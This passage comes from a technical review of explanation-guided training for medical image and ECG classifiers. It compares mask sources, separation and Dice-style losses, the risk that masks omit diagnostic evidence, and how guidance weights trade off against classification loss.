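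Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on four collections of everyday photographs (VLCS) and on animal photographs from four locations (Terra Incognita). They also tried replacing the learned mask with one from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, or with the brightness of each pixel.

| Mask | VLCS, average accuracy (%) | Terra Incognita, average accuracy (%) | Data sets where it beat no guidance |
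|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 78.7 | |
| SAM | 85.7 | 78.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.4 | 78.4 | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN's learned mask | 87.4 | 81.0 | 6 of 8 |

In most cases, Hong and colleagues' models were no more accurate with SAM or brightness masks than with no guidance, although they write that both masks brought an improvement. Overall, SAM's masks did no better than pixel brightness, which is unrelated to the label. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, improved results with automatic masks on medical images, using a text prompt such as "lungs" to specify what the segmentation model should find.

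ALIGN also did better than ordinary training in eight of 12 tests in which the networks trained on one VLCS collection and were tested on another. The average gain was 1.3 points, although one result was 7.6 points worse.

In medicine, this method risks reinforcing shortcuts. The masker learns which regions matter from the classifier, so if the classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a mask over that label will score well, and guidance would then strengthen the classifier's reliance on it. The masks save annotation work because they are made without clinical knowledge, but the reason for using masks was to supply that knowledge.

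*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) gives further evidence that mask quality matters. More reliable guidance maps raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on one unfamiliar photograph collection and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another. Replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad gave accuracies of 44.5% and 50.2%, so on the first collection a better attribution map helped almost as much as better guidance.

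### A loss that needs no human marks

The loss that Shu and colleagues use to keep the maps for different findings distinct needs no human marks:

separation loss = average over all pairs of findings of |Aᵢ · Aⱼ| / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of maps Aᵢ and Aⱼ. It is 0.96 for the maps (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and 0.36 for (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The human part of the guidance is a version of the Dice loss with an extra penalty for false positives. Both losses have a guidance weight of 1.

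The networks were trained and tested on 3,578 X-rays that radiologists had checked for four findings. Adding expert masks to the separation loss raised F1 from 67.6% to 69.4%, although this gain is about the size of the variation between training runs. The combination also reduced the drop in AUC between validation and test data from 2.5 points to 1.5. In their workshop slides, Shu and colleagues report that the network trained with both found 69.7% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse), compared with 63.8% for the unguided network.

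The study used a fixed number of expert masks, so its results can't show how many the separation loss could replace. The loss can also favor wrong maps and penalize correct ones. Two maps that highlight different corners of the image have a similarity of zero, even if neither corner shows any disease. And if fluid and infection affect the same part of a lung, two correct maps should overlap, but the loss penalizes that overlap.

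### Masks that leave out evidence

A mask that omits useful evidence may be more harmful than one that includes too much. Hong and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor that uses only some of the relevant features can't have a lower expected error than the best one that uses them all. Its error is higher if the omitted features add any information about the label.

Suppose 100 patients have irregular RR intervals, and 80 of them have atrial fibrillation. The other 20 have visible P waves and a different condition. A network restricted to RR intervals can't tell the groups apart, so it does best by diagnosing fibrillation every time, and it will be wrong about 20 patients. A network that also uses P waves could be right about all 100. EXGnet's mask of RR intervals creates a milder form of this risk.

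Direct evidence of clinical harm from such a mask is scarce. In the closest case, *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) found that removing everything around a skin lesion significantly worsened classification. Using the same kind of mask in other ways improved it, and automatic masks did about as well as manual ones. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) explains that such removal can discard features such as redness and pigment in the surrounding skin and the transition at the lesion's edge. A guidance loss should do less harm because it leaves the surrounding skin visible, whereas these masks altered the image itself.

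The guidance studies offer only hints, such as Wang and colleagues' mixed results with permuted maps. Shu and colleagues suggest that strong agreement with human marks can reduce accuracy, but the decline in their study was smaller than the variation between training runs. The most direct test would be to gradually narrow a correct clinical mask and measure diagnostic accuracy at each step, but no study discussed here did this.

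Evidence outside a mask may equally be a shortcut. For *Mask of truth* (2024), a radiology resident examined chest X-rays with the lungs removed and found only 2 of 35 conditions. This supports the suspicion in the paper that its network was using features experts would consider irrelevant. However, one of the two conditions was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. A guidance mask of the lungs would have marked the heart as irrelevant and discouraged the correct diagnosis.

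### Conditions with no known region on the ECG

For some conditions, even a perfect annotator would not know what to mark on an ECG. Doctors normally use ultrasound, not an ECG, to measure the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the left ventricle pumped out with each beat. Yet *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a network that detects an ejection fraction of 35% or less from an ECG with an AUC of 0.93. Its developers trained it on over 44,000 patients and tested it on more than 52,000. It found 86.3% of patients with the condition and correctly cleared 85.7% of those without it.

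According to Shaulian and colleagues, a human reader can't extract this information from the same recording, and networks can detect subtle patterns spread across several leads. The ultrasound provides a reliable label but doesn't show which part of the recording to mark. If an annotator marked the QRS complex as relevant because it reflects the ventricles' activity, training would discourage the network from using evidence elsewhere.

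The problem can arise even for a familiar condition. Other networks estimate the risk of atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded during normal rhythm. These ECGs show P waves and no fibrillation, so an annotator looking for the usual signs would find nothing to mark.

An unfamiliar pattern might still be a shortcut, such as a trace left by a machine used mainly for very sick patients. Following patients over time can help show whether it is. Some patients with a normal ejection fraction had a positive result from the network. These results looked like false alarms, but the patients were more likely than others to develop poor heart function later. This suggests that the network had detected early disease, though a shortcut related to general ill health could produce the same result. Even for these conditions, annotators can mark obvious noise as irrelevant.

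IECG omits guidance for a recording when its rules can't produce a mask. This is sensible for that recording, but guidance on other recordings may still limit later uses of the network. If the network has learned from guidance to discard parts of the signal that the rules never mark, the new final layer that Nguyen and colleagues train for each task can't recover them. Their classification tests covered the 71 diagnostic categories in PTB-XL, but not reduced ejection fraction.

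### Whether a soft penalty preserves useful evidence

Supporters of guidance can reply that a guidance loss is only a penalty, so the network will still use evidence outside the mask if it improves the diagnosis enough. To allow for this, Hossain and colleagues designed their loss to act only when attribution outside the mask dominates. They also train without guidance for five passes through the data, then gradually raise the guidance weight to a maximum of 0.1.

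Whether the reply works for other methods depends on the guidance weight. If evidence outside the mask raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 80% to 95%, it lowers the classification loss by log(0.95 / 0.80), or 0.17. The table estimates the guidance penalty for keeping 30% of a network's attribution outside the mask. The estimate for IECG assumes that the other 70% is spread evenly over the marked tokens, and the estimate for Shu and colleagues assumes that the map and mask have the same total size.

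| Method | Guidance weight | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, mask covering up to 70% of the image | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rao and colleagues, boxes on all photographs | 0.005 | 0.0015 |
| Rao and colleagues, boxes on 1% of photographs | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Faruqui and Dubey | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Faruqui and Dubey | 1 | 0.3 |
| IECG | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Shu and colleagues, expert masks | 1 | at least 0.3 |

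At a weight of 1, the network can reduce its total loss by ignoring the evidence, even though the diagnosis becomes less certain. At the lower weights, ignoring it would increase the loss. The network is more likely to ignore evidence that only confirms a diagnosis, because raising the probability from 98% to 99% reduces the classification loss by only 0.01, less than most of the penalties in the table.

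These comparisons are rough because the methods differ in their classification losses. If Faruqui and Dubey average theirs over 14 findings, for example, the reduction in classification loss for one finding falls from 0.17 to 0.012, and even a penalty weight of 0.1 would be too strong. IECG's other losses concern written reports, so its penalty can't be compared directly with diagnostic accuracy. EXGnet's losses favour following the evidence. Showrav and colleagues count the ECG network's classification loss twice, so the reduction is 0.34, while lowering the correlation between map and mask by 0.3 adds only 0.06 to the total loss.

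The same weight can have different effects in different studies. A weight of 1 did not harm IECG's classification, but it greatly reduced accuracy in Uddin and colleagues' study of brain scans.

A soft penalty protects rare signs least. Suppose an unmarked sign appears in one recording out of 50, and the network has to check the same region in every recording to find it. Finding the sign would reduce the average loss by 0.17 / 50, or 0.0034, while Faruqui and Dubey's penalty, at a weight of 0.1, would add 0.03 for every recording. Training would therefore favour ignoring the region, unless the network could learn to check it without the map highlighting it.
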